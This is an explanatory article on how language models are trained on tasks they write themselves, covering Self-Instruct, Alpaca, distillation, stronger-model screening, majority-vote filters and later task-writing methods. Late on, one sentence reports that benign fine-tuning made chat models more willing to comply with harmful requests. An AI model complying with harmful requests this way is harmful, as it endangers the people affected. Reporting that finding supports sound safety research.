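# Self-generated training tasks for language models, screened by a stronger model and by people

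## Why models write their own training data, and who does what

Developers train language models partly on text that language models wrote. In one common version, a model invents tasks, such as questions, exercises or requests, and writes an answer to each. A more capable model then removes bad examples, people read a sample of what remains, and the developers train the first model on the rest. Some teams repeat the cycle with the improved model. This yields far more examples than human writers could produce for the same money, but it also lets a model's mistakes into its own training data.

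The policy model is the model being trained. A screening model is another model, usually a stronger one, that accepts, rejects, scores or corrects the training examples.

### What a model learns from after pretraining

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Developers have mostly gathered that text from the public internet at almost no cost. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated that paying people to write it would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, even if the writers produced 30 words a minute and earned $3.85 an hour.

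Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which is not the same as answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A model fresh from pretraining may carry on with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning changes this. Developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, adjusting it to reduce the quantity

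$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where x is the task, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to each token. Pretraining uses the same formula. The difference is that the sum now usually covers only the answer, while the task serves as context. The model therefore learns to produce whatever the answer contains, and a wrong answer becomes more probable just as a right one would.

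Reinforcement learning, which often follows, needs tasks and a way to score the policy model's own attempts, but no example answers to imitate. For a verifiable task, a program scores the attempt by comparing a number with the answer key or running code against tests. For essays or advice, developers usually rely on a reward model, which is trained on comparisons between better and worse responses and gives each response a single quality score.

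The tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. If its attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. Lambert reports that many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. As the model improves, more of these problems become too easy, so developers keep needing new ones.

### Why human-written tasks are costly and narrow

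*Unnatural Instructions* (2022), an early experiment with machine-written tasks, reported that each generated example cost about $0.02. It estimated that human annotation would cost $0.50 to $1.00 per example, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. On a test of human-written tasks, training on the generated data gave worse results than training on the same number of human-written examples, but better results than training on human-written data that cost the same.

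The price gap has since grown. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts the price of annotation by a model at 0.1 to 1 cent per example. Lambert considers about a million tasks enough for an excellent start to the later stages of training. At these rates, a million examples would cost $1,000 to $10,000 from a model and at least $500,000 from people. He estimates that each comparison used to train a reward model costs $1 to more than $10 from a person in 2026, and less than one cent from a model. Computing is a minor expense for a small model. In *Balancing the Budget*, a training run on 10,000 school maths problems took about an hour on hardware that rents for $1.75 an hour.

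More money would not fully solve the problem, because people run short of ideas. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, point out that writing a training example takes creativity to think of a new task and expertise to solve it, and that human writers tend to produce the kinds of task researchers already know well. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey of the field, also describes human-written collections as limited in variety, but finds that they contain few errors.

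People still do some of this work. Lambert argues that, for instruction tuning, strong models now write better answers than most human writers can supply in bulk, but that people are still needed for the hardest problems and for establishing the right answer. Spending by AI firms seems to support this. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg report that these firms pay for lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade models' answers. Handshake, which supplies such contractors, has reached nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from AI training.

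### Four roles, and one wrong answer

Each training example involves four roles: a task writer, an answer writer, a screener for the pair, and the model that learns from it. One model can fill all four roles, or several models and people can share them.

In an invented example, developers show the policy model a few seed tasks that people wrote and ask for a similar one. The model writes, "A school orders 50 bread rolls. The bakery packs them in bags of 6. How many bags does the school receive?" It then answers, "50 ÷ 6 = 8.33, so the school receives 8 bags."

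The task is fine and the division is right, but the conclusion is wrong. Eight bags hold 48 rolls, so the school needs a ninth for the last two. If the task and its answer pass screening, they join the task pool, the growing collection from which developers draw examples for later prompts. They also enter the training data, and training on them teaches the policy model to round down. What happens to them depends on who does which job.

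| Arrangement | Writes the task | Writes the answer | Screens | Source of the knowledge in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Policy model | Policy model | Policy model or simple rules | Policy model |
| Distillation | Policy model | Stronger model | Optional | Stronger model |
| Accept or reject | Policy model | Policy model | Stronger model | Policy model |
| Correction | Policy model | Policy model, then stronger model | Stronger model | Both |

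#### The model alone

Without outside help, the policy model can attempt the bread-roll problem several times and keep the most common answer. This corrects an occasional mistake in rounding, but if the model usually rounds down, a clear majority of its attempts will give 8 and it will keep the wrong answer.

A model can improve by training on its own output because its attempts vary in quality, and training on the better ones makes good attempts more frequent. This works only if the selection is better than chance. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3 models answer questions from an existing collection and check their own answers, keeping only those that passed every check. After training on these answers, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 16.7 percentage points on held-out maths tests and 8.3 on coding. When they trained it on unfiltered answers to the coding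 questions, it became worse than it was before training.

In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote the tasks too. For each maths problem it answered inconsistently, the model wrote easier related problems, tried each one eight times, and kept up to two on which at least six attempts agreed. A frozen copy of the model, given the worked solutions, then scored the training copy's attempts at the original problem, and the training copy learned to match those scores. When the models answered without a long reasoning stage, average accuracy rose by 13.2 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 22.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. With that stage, the gains were 2.7 and 3.1 points.

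Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model that took no part in the training, audited the smaller model's problems. It judged 78% of the problems kept by the agreement rule to be well posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of the rejected ones. The rule therefore removed many faulty problems, but about one in five of those it kept were still faulty.

In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) identify the quality of the filter as the bottleneck in this kind of self-improvement. They warn that a model that both writes and judges its training data may amplify its own biases, which is the main argument for using a second model.

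#### Distillation

In distillation, one model learns from answers that another, usually stronger, model wrote. The stronger model receives the bread-roll task without the policy model's attempt and writes its own solution, which reaches the answer 9, so "8 bags" never becomes a candidate.

Distillation once meant only training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Training on the teacher's finished text is simpler and uses the same formula as instruction tuning, with the teacher's words as y. The tasks can come from anywhere. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) defines distillation in terms of the teacher's answers to "separately available prompts", and treats generating questions and answers together as a separate case.

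Wang and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the answers. They kept GPT-3's tasks, had a stronger model answer them again, and trained GPT-3 on the new pairs. In human ratings, this model beat the one trained on GPT-3's own answers by 10%. *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) reports that Alpaca soon applied the approach to a small open model, LLaMA-7B, using the output of a larger OpenAI model. The paper also objects, partly on privacy grounds, to the dependence on powerful closed models that such projects create.

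Distillation has limits even when a strong teacher is available. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) compared it with ordinary training on the same human-annotated data and found that its advantage shrank as the data grew. A student may also copy methods it cannot carry out. In *Agentic-R1* (2025), a student that learned from tool-using teachers sometimes wrote faulty code for problems it could have solved more reliably by plain reasoning.

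#### Accepting, rejecting and correcting

A stronger model can instead leave the writing to the policy model and check the result. Given the bread-roll problem and the answer "8 bags", it works out that the answer should be 9, and what the policy model can learn depends on what the stronger model does next.

If it only accepts or rejects, the pair goes in the bin. The screening model's own working, with the 9 in it, stays out of the training data. The policy model receives no new text from outside, and each verdict carries at most one bit of information, a yes or a no. The developers can ask the policy model to try again, and if a later attempt reaches 9, that attempt can go in. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts is right is

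$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

where p is the chance that a single attempt is right. With p at one in five, eight attempts include a right answer 83% of the time. At one in a hundred the figure falls to about 8%, and at zero no screening model, however capable, will find anything to accept. Accept-or-reject screening can make a model more reliable at what it already does some of the time. It can also pass on the screening model's standards, since thousands of verdicts together decide which habits survive. But it cannot supply a fact or a method that never appears in the policy model's attempts.

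Correction can add steps that the student model did not write. In this example, the stronger model keeps the division, replaces the last step with "8 bags hold only 48 rolls, so the school needs 9", and sends the repaired answer to training. Because the new step comes from the stronger model, correction is partly distillation. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a comparison condition of this type, in which a larger frozen model finds the first wrong step in a student's solution, briefly explains the error, and writes the rest correctly. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the teacher also receives the known correct answer when a student's draft has gone wrong, so some of the knowledge comes from the answer key. The method can use failed drafts that a filter would discard, which matters most on hard problems, where most drafts fail.

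Outside text has drawbacks, though. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a teacher model rewrote the reasoning in training responses. The rewrites strengthened the traits the researchers wanted to instil, but lowered accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, whichever model had written the first version. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), student models became better at predicting the text of corrections, but this did not guarantee that they would apply them when answering. That pilot is weak evidence, since it used at most 25 test questions and the models already got 86 to 92% of them right.

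Self-Instruct is the best-known early procedure. In its main 2022 experiment, GPT-3 wrote the tasks and answers, simple rules filtered them, and GPT-3 was then trained on the result. No stronger model screened the data. Wang and colleagues suggested that future work could use human annotators or a reward model to select better examples, and later work added the stronger screener. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents Self-Instruct as a way to train smaller models on data from a stronger one, but that describes Alpaca.

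### Where people come in

Suppose the screening model makes the same mistake as the policy model and accepts "8 bags". The last chance to catch the error is spot review, in which people check a sample of the data. If 10,000 examples have passed screening and a reviewer reads 200 at random, the reviewer has a 2% chance of seeing this one.

People check only a sample of the generated examples because checking every one is expensive. *MMInstruct* (2024), which generated tasks about images, had people inspect and correct every example. Generating an example cost $0.0004 and correcting it cost $0.13, more than 300 times as much. Nearly all of the money went to people, though the whole collection still cost only about one-sixth of the $817,320 that the team estimated for writing everything by hand.

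A reviewer who does find the bread-roll problem can delete it, but that removes only one bad example from 10,000. Checking whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere is more useful. If a hundred other accepted problems also round down where they should round up, the sample should contain about two of them. The developers can then search the data for problems of that type and change the screening model's instructions before the next batch.

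## The original Self-Instruct procedure and its results

Wang and colleagues published Self-Instruct in December 2022. They ran it on OpenAI's GPT-3 as a base model, meaning one that has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so the numbers below are of historical interest, but many later papers keep most of the procedure and change only one or two steps.

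A task in Self-Instruct consists of an instruction and at least one instance, meaning an answer and any input the instruction requires. For example, "Sort the given list" requires a list as its input, while an instance of "Write an essay about school safety" is just the essay.

### The steps

1. The researchers and their labmates write 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one instance. These are the first contents of the task pool.
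2. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model. It numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the prompt at "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list with up to seven new instructions.
3. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one whose answer comes from a small set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The prompt shows it 12 instructions that are and 19 that are not.
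4. GPT-3 writes the instances. For most tasks it writes the input and then the answer. For classification tasks it first writes the possible labels, and then an input to go with each.
5. Simple rules remove bad or repetitive material. An instruction goes if it overlaps too much with one already in the pool, if it is too long or too short, or if it contains a word such as "image", "picture" or "graph", since GPT-3 could only handle text. An instance goes if it duplicates another, if it has the same input as another but a different answer, or if its answer merely repeats the input.
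6. The surviving tasks join the pool, and the program returns to step 2.
7. Once the pool is large enough, the researchers train GPT-3 to produce each answer from its instruction and input. They vary the layout, for example by sometimes putting "Task:" in front, so that the model does not depend on one format.

The two generated instructions in each prompt are there for variety. GPT-3 sampled tokens with some randomness when generating instructions, but always took the most probable next token when generating instances.

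The order in step 4 matters because GPT-3 tended to write inputs for some labels more than others. When it wrote inputs first for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. A model trained on such data could do well by answering "no error" every time. Starting from the labels guarantees some inputs for each one, but GPT-3 may then write a sentence that does not fit its label. Wang and colleagues still listed unbalanced labels among the method's problems.

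### Measuring overlap with ROUGE-L

The overlap rule in step 5 uses ROUGE-L, one of the measures that Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced for scoring machine-written summaries. It looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, ignoring any other words in between. In its usual form the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}}{m + n}$$

where LCS is the number of words in that shared series, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts in words. The result runs from 0, for no shared words, to 1, for identical texts. Self-Instruct adds a new instruction only if its score against every instruction in the pool is below 0.7.

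For example, all six words of "Write a story about a dog" appear in the same order in "Write a short story about a lost dog", which has eight words. The score is therefore 2 × 6 / (6 + 8), or 0.86. If one of these instructions is already in the pool, the rule rejects the other.

The rule compares only wording, so it can reject a distinct task or admit a near-duplicate. "Sort the list in ascending order" and "Sort the list in descending order" score 0.83, although they ask for opposite results. "Compose a tale featuring a dog" and "Write a story about a dog" score only 0.5, so the pool can hold both.

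None of the rules in step 5 checks whether an answer is right. The bread-roll problem, with its answer of 8 bags, would pass them all if the pool held nothing with similar wording.

### What GPT-3 produced

The procedure produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances and cost about $600. About a fifth of the instructions were classification tasks. The answers were short, averaging 18.9 words.

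To check quality, one of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen instructions with one instance each.

| Question | Share answered yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the answer correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Is everything valid? | 54% |

In a sample of 200 examples, 46% had at least one fault, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at completing them.

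One good example has the instruction "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels". The input is "hello", and the answer correctly gives five letters and two vowels. In one bad example, the instruction is to find which of several interviewees has the highest salary. The input lists five or so numbers for each person but doesn't label any as a salary, and the answer is "Highest salary". The reviewer accepted the instruction but rejected the input and the answer.

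The reviewer may have been lenient. One example the reviewer marked fully valid is a paragraph on tying shoelaces, in which the reader pulls one end of the lace through a loop, winds the lace around the shoe several times and tucks in the end. It reads like instructions, but following it would not produce a normal bow.

### What training on the data achieved

Wang and colleagues first tested the trained model on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks written by researchers. The model saw only a description of each task, with no worked examples. They again used ROUGE-L, this time to compare the model's answer with a reference answer, and multiplied the score by 100.

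GPT-3's score on this test rose from 6.8 to 39.9 after it was trained on data it had generated itself. This was nearly as high as the 40.8 scored by InstructGPT-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human-written demonstrations and private user data.

GPT-3's starting score of 6.8 was well below the 25.7 scored by T5-LM, a base model one-sixteenth its size. GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop when it should, which greatly lowers a ROUGE-L score. If the right answer is one word and a model gives that word followed by 30 others, it scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 31), or about 6 out of 100. Some of the 33-point gain therefore probably came from learning to give an answer and stop.

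For a second test, the researchers wrote 252 new tasks closer to ordinary use, such as drafting emails and writing code. People who had written these tasks rated the models' responses from A to D without knowing which model produced each one. The share rated A (valid and satisfying) comes from response counts that the paper's first author repeats in his dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025).

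| Model | ROUGE-L on 119 research tasks | Rated A on 252 everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 before training | 6.8 | 0% |
| GPT-3 with T0 data (human-written) | 37.9 | 17% |
| GPT-3 with Self-Instruct data | 39.9 | 44% |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 | 51% |
| GPT-3 with Super-NaturalInstructions data (human-written) | 49.5 | 29% |
| GPT-3 with Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions data | 51.6 | 33% |

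The Self-Instruct model was five points behind InstructGPT-001 when responses with minor flaws also counted as acceptable. OpenAI's later InstructGPT-003 was well ahead of both, with 76% of its responses rated A.

Training on the human-written data from Super-NaturalInstructions gave better results on new tasks from the same collection, which shared its style and format. The generated data did better on everyday tasks, where adding the human-written data to it lowered the ratings.

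However, the everyday test may have favoured Self-Instruct. The same research group wrote the seed tasks and the test tasks, and the seed instructions overlapped more with the everyday tasks (an average ROUGE-L of 0.34 with the closest match) than with the research tasks (0.21). The reported ratings also come from a single person, but a second rater found the same trends, and the two agreed well on which responses were acceptable.

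#### More data, and better answers

The researchers then varied the number of instructions and repeated the human ratings. Training on the 175 seed tasks alone raised the share of A ratings from zero to 31.0%. The full set of about 52,000 instructions raised it to 44.4%, but the share barely rose after about 16,000. On the 119 research tasks, performance levelled off after a few hundred instructions.

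Better answers improved the model even when adding more tasks no longer did. In the experiment mentioned earlier, replacing GPT-3's answers with InstructGPT-003's raised the share of A ratings from 44.4% to 54.4%. GPT-3's tasks were evidently good enough to train a better model than its own answers allowed. The experiment does not isolate the effect of correctness, though, because a stronger model's answers also differ in style, length and detail.

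### Unnatural Instructions and Alpaca

Two other projects from the same few months used similar steps but gave the roles to different models.

| Project | Seed examples | Writes tasks and answers | Screens | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 | GPT-3 | Simple rules | GPT-3 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 15 | text-davinci-002 | Simple rules | T5-LM, 11 billion parameters |
| Alpaca | 175 | text-davinci-003 | Simple rules | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters |

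The two davinci models in the table are versions of InstructGPT, so they already followed instructions. Self-Instruct was the only one of the three projects that trained a model on its own output. The other two used distillation, in which a stronger model wrote both the tasks and the answers.

*Unnatural Instructions*, also from December 2022, started from 15 examples in five sets of three. A model was given one set and generated a fourth task, including its input and any limits on the form of the answer, with some randomness in word choice for variety. It then generated the answer in a separate step, without randomness, to improve accuracy. Combining the two steps lowered the trained model's score by 1.7 points. The procedure produced 68,478 examples, and rewording the instructions brought the total to 240,670.

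Even with a stronger model generating the examples, only 113 of 200 sampled examples (56.5%) were correct, about the same as in Self-Instruct. Another 21.5% had wrong answers, 17.5% had inputs that did not match the task, and 4.5% had incomprehensible instructions. The two checks used different reviewers and criteria, so the similar totals do not show that the two generating models were equally reliable. The model trained on the generated data still scored 42.0 on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities, compared with 34.6 for a model trained on the same number of human-written examples.

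In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (March 2023) started from the 175 Self-Instruct seed tasks and had text-davinci-003 write about 52,000 new ones with answers, for less than $500. They simplified the procedure by having the model write 20 instructions at a time and one instance for each, and by dropping the separate treatment of classification tasks. Training LLaMA 7B on this data took three hours and cost less than $100.

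Five of the student authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on the everyday tasks from Self-Instruct, without knowing which model had written each response. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. But Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974. Alpaca had learned to write like the larger model without acquiring all of its knowledge. Later researchers also found many errors in Alpaca's training data, and the dataset became a standard test case for screening by stronger models.

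### Why such faulty data helped

Nearly half of the Self-Instruct examples contained errors, but training on them still improved GPT-3 a great deal. Wang and colleagues noted that most of the faulty examples were partly correct or at least in the right format. They also suspected that large models already learn much about instructions in pretraining, so instruction tuning is mostly a light adjustment. If so, GPT-3 mainly learned from the data to recognise a request, reply in a suitable form and stop.

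The results from the 175 seed tasks fit this explanation. So few examples can teach a model very little about the world, yet training on them produced more than two-thirds of the final share of A ratings.

An experiment in *Unnatural Instructions* is stronger evidence, because it included answers whose form was wrong. The researchers trained T5-LM on sets of 2,000 examples, varying which models wrote them. When text-davinci-002 wrote both the tasks and the answers, the trained model scored 48.7 on human-written tasks. When GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers, it scored 44.2. When GPT-3 wrote both, it scored 4.1. GPT-3's answers often began correctly but then ran on into repetition or other subjects, and the trained model learned to do the same, so the correct beginnings helped it little.

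Self-Instruct probably avoided this problem because of how its prompts were written. Each prompt contained several completed tasks before the one GPT-3 had to answer, and the program cut off the text when GPT-3 began another task. In *Unnatural Instructions*, the prompt for writing answers contained only the task to be answered.

Faults in the instructions may matter less than faults in the answers. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) shuffled the words in the instructions of Alpaca tasks, then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on those tasks with answers from GPT-4. Shuffling at least half the words often gave strong results, and in some cases a model trained on completely shuffled instructions beat one trained on the originals. The answers were left intact, so the experiment did not test whether wrong answers are harmless.

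Scattered errors should also do less damage than one might expect from their number, because all the examples train the model to reply to the request, while a wrong date in one and a bad sum in another push it in unrelated directions. This no longer holds when the errors follow a pattern, such as when the answers to many problems are all rounded down.

#### Form and facts can move in opposite directions

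The tests of Self-Instruct mainly measured whether the model did what the task required, so they could have missed a loss of factual knowledge. Later experiments with similar data showed such a loss. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge chooses between responses, rose from 39.8% to 50.5%. Its accuracy on 229 factual questions outside the training data reached 86.9% partway through training, then fell to 79.5%.

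The paper attributes the fall to the model absorbing the examples' factual content, true or not, so correcting Alpaca's errors might not prevent it. A different training method, which the paper calls self-distillation, prevented most of the fall. With it, factual accuracy ended at 85.2% and the preference rate at 52.3%.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse on knowledge questions than models trained on only 240. If a model learns the form of a good answer from a few hundred examples, the next thousand may bring little benefit to offset that drop.

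### Why the result may not carry over to current models

In 2022, before GPT-3 was trained on Self-Instruct data, none of its responses to the everyday tasks earned an A. Even a mediocre example of a direct answer was better than its usual output, so training on such examples carried little risk. Most models in use now already follow instructions. Self-Instruct data teaches them little new about the form of an answer, and it still contains wrong answers.

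A model can pick up bad habits from the form of its training answers. *InstructReplay* (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models, each on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from specialised fields. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the models' usual answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After training, the models gave short answers to everything. When asked for a letter to a friend entirely in lowercase, one model replied with a single sentence and used capitals. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the share of responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%.

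The Self-Instruct answers averaged 18.9 words, about as short as these. Training on them in 2022 taught GPT-3 to stop rambling, but training a current model on them could teach it to leave out its reasoning or ignore part of a request. I infer this risk from the length of the answers, since *InstructReplay* did not train on Self-Instruct data.

Instruction-tuned models can also lose safety behaviour. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that seven chat models became more likely to comply with harmful requests in all 21 training runs that used Alpaca data with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters.

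Even for a base model, answers from a closely related model are not always good training data. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) first trained a base model on maths solutions from stronger models. The trained model then wrote new solutions, and a fresh copy of the base model learned from those. This copy was less accurate than the model trained on the stronger models' solutions. GPT-3 had improved after training on its own answers in 2022, but it was compared with a model that could barely answer.

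## Later ways of writing tasks and checking answers

About four in ten of the answers that GPT-3 wrote for Self-Instruct were wrong, and most of the tasks in Alpaca were easy. Later methods improve the tasks, the answers or both. Most of these methods could in principle use only the policy model, but researchers often used a stronger model as well, and some of the best-known gains are partly due to it.

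### Writing better tasks

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Align (2023) | Seed tasks and 20 types of awkward question | Questions on many topics | Narrow coverage |
| Evol-Instruct (2023) | Existing instructions | Harder or rarer instructions | Tasks that are too easy |
| Instruction backtranslation (2023) | Human-written web text | An instruction that the text answers | Poor model-written answers |
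| CoT-Self-Instruct (2025) | Two seed tasks | One new task, planned before writing | Shallow or unsound tasks |

#### Choosing topics first

A model that continues a list of examples tends to stay close to them. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) widened the range by specifying each question's type and topic beforehand. The researchers listed 20 types of question that a language model cannot answer or may get wrong, such as those requiring legal expertise or real-time information. LLaMA-65B, a base model, generated topics, such as water, for each type. After removing duplicate topics, the researchers had the model write new questions for each combination of type and topic, and added them to the output of ordinary Self-Instruct.

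LLaMA also wrote the answers. Its prompt contained 16 principles, such as being candid about what it does not know, and five worked examples in which an assistant first notes which principles apply. In one, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025, and the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and says it cannot tell. The researchers then removed the principles and trained LLaMA on the questions and answers, so that it would follow the principles without seeing them. People wrote fewer than 300 lines in all: 195 seed prompts, the 16 principles and the five examples.

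The principles help most where the right response is to admit ignorance. They give the model no way to detect a confident mistake, so the wrong answer "8 bags" would still enter the training data. The trained model also often replied too briefly and sometimes recited Wikipedia passages that did not address the question. Sun and colleagues added another round of training on longer answers to correct both problems.

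#### Rewriting tasks to make them harder

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites existing instructions over several rounds. For each instruction, a program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random. The first five make the task harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more specific, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding complicated input such as code. The sixth produces a new, rarer instruction in the same field. The first five prompts limit each rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words, because the researchers expected that suddenly introducing many very complex instructions would harm training.

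One rewrite of the bread-roll problem might add that the bakery charges $3 a bag and ask for the total price. The solver must round up to nine bags before multiplying, which gives $27. A model that rounds down to eight will answer $24, so the old mistake also makes its answer to the harder task wrong.

Four rules discard failed rewrites:

- ChatGPT judges that the new version adds nothing to the old one.
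- The response to it contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which suggests that the model could not answer.
- The response consists only of punctuation and common filler words.
- The new instruction copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

The original instruction then returns to the pool for another attempt in the next round. As in Self-Instruct, none of the rules tests whether an answer is right.

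Four rounds of rewriting expanded Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into a collection of 250,000. ChatGPT wrote both the rewrites and the answers, so training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 70,000 of them was distillation. Ten annotators compared the new model's responses with those of Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. The new model's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on a test the team had built to include harder tasks, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test. It lost to ChatGPT overall, by 28.0% to 40.8%, but beat it on the hardest tasks, by 42.9% to 35.0%.

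The rewriting may not need such a strong model. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) compared Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters over three rounds of rewriting. The smaller one wrote more complex instructions, and training on them gave better results on IFEval, a test of following precise requirements. Some of its instructions became so complex that they were hard to understand, and these lowered performance. A small policy model can therefore raise the difficulty of its own tasks, but it may make some of them too complex.

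#### Starting from the answer

Instruction backtranslation reverses the usual order by starting with the answer. The model takes a passage that a person wrote on the web and writes an instruction to go with it. Given a passage on keeping bread fresh, for example, it might write "How should I store a loaf?"

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) began with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. They trained one copy of LLaMA to write answers from instructions and another to write instructions from answers. The second copy wrote instructions for 502,133 passages from the web, and the first rated each pair of instruction and passage on a five-point scale. The researchers then trained an improved model on the best pairs and used it to rate all the pairs again. This time 41,821 pairs, about one in twelve, scored at least 4.5 and went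 into the final training data.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on unrated pairs did not improve its ability to follow instructions, however many pairs the researchers used. Training on the top-rated pairs did improve it, and adding more of them kept helping. A model's ratings of its own data were useful here, perhaps because many faults were easy to spot, such as an instruction that did not match its passage.

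GPT-4 judged the 65-billion-parameter version better than text-davinci-003 on 83.7% of test prompts, compared with 71.8% for Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written examples. Scores on other tests were mixed. A 33-billion-parameter version rose from 49.5% to 55.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but fell from 82.2% to 74.5% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Web text also contains errors, and having a model rate a passage does not verify its facts.

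#### Reasoning before writing

In Self-Instruct, the model writes a new task straight after reading the examples, with no chance to work out first whether the task makes sense or has an answer. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) lets the model work this out before writing the task, using chain of thought (CoT), which is reasoning that a model writes out step by step.

The model receives two seed tasks. For a verifiable task, it analyzes their subject, difficulty and purpose, plans a new problem of similar difficulty with a short answer, then writes and solves it. For an open-ended request, it lists what the two seeds have in common, then plans and writes a new request without an answer. The seeds for an open-ended request come from the same category, such as creative or technical work, because combining a story prompt with a coding prompt could produce an unnatural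 request.

### Checking answers by trying again

A majority vote, in which developers keep the most common of several answers, corrects a model's occasional mistakes but not its habitual ones. Developers can also set a vote threshold, such as half the votes, and drop any task on which no answer reaches it. Both methods require only computing time.

Suppose the policy model gets a multiplication such as 17 × 24 right in 60% of attempts, and gives each of four different wrong answers in 10%. On bread-roll problems it rounds down in 70% of attempts and correctly rounds up in the other 30%. When there are only two possible answers, the chance that the right one wins a vote among an odd number n of independent attempts is

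$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where p is the chance that a single attempt is right. With p at 0.3 and 11 attempts, this comes to about 8%. The correct multiplication, whose rivals split the remaining votes, wins about 95% of the time. The table gives the expected results for 100 problems of each kind, counting ties as wrong.

| How the answer is chosen | Multiplication: right / wrong / dropped | Bread rolls: right / wrong / dropped |
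|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60 / 40 / 0 | 30 / 70 / 0 |
| Most frequent of 11 | 95 / 5 / 0 | 8 / 92 / 0 |
| Most frequent of 11, with more than half the votes | 75 / 0 / 25 | 8 / 92 / 0 |
| Most frequent of 11, if it matches the answer written with the task | 57 / 0 / 43 | 2 / 65 / 33 |

Voting with a threshold removes the scattered multiplication mistakes but raises the number of rounding mistakes from 70 to 92. More than half of the remaining answers are still wrong, and all of the wrong ones now share the rounding mistake. Errors with a pattern do more damage in training than scattered ones. Adding attempts makes the rounding mistake more likely to win the vote, and with 101 attempts the right number of bags would almost never win.

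The last row of the table is answer-consistency, the filter Yu and colleagues proposed. The model writes an answer along with the task, then attempts the finished task several times, and the developers drop the task if the majority vote differs from the original answer. The comparison is useful because the model wrote the original answer with its plan for the problem in view, but works only from the finished text in later attempts. If the model left a planned number out of the question, the two answers will probably differ.

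The table is based on the assumption that the original answer is no more reliable than any other attempt. On this basis, answer-consistency removes about a third of the bread-roll problems, but nearly all of those it keeps have wrong answers. It tests agreement more strictly, but two answers can agree and still be wrong because the same tendency to round down can produce both.

### What reasoning and filtering achieved

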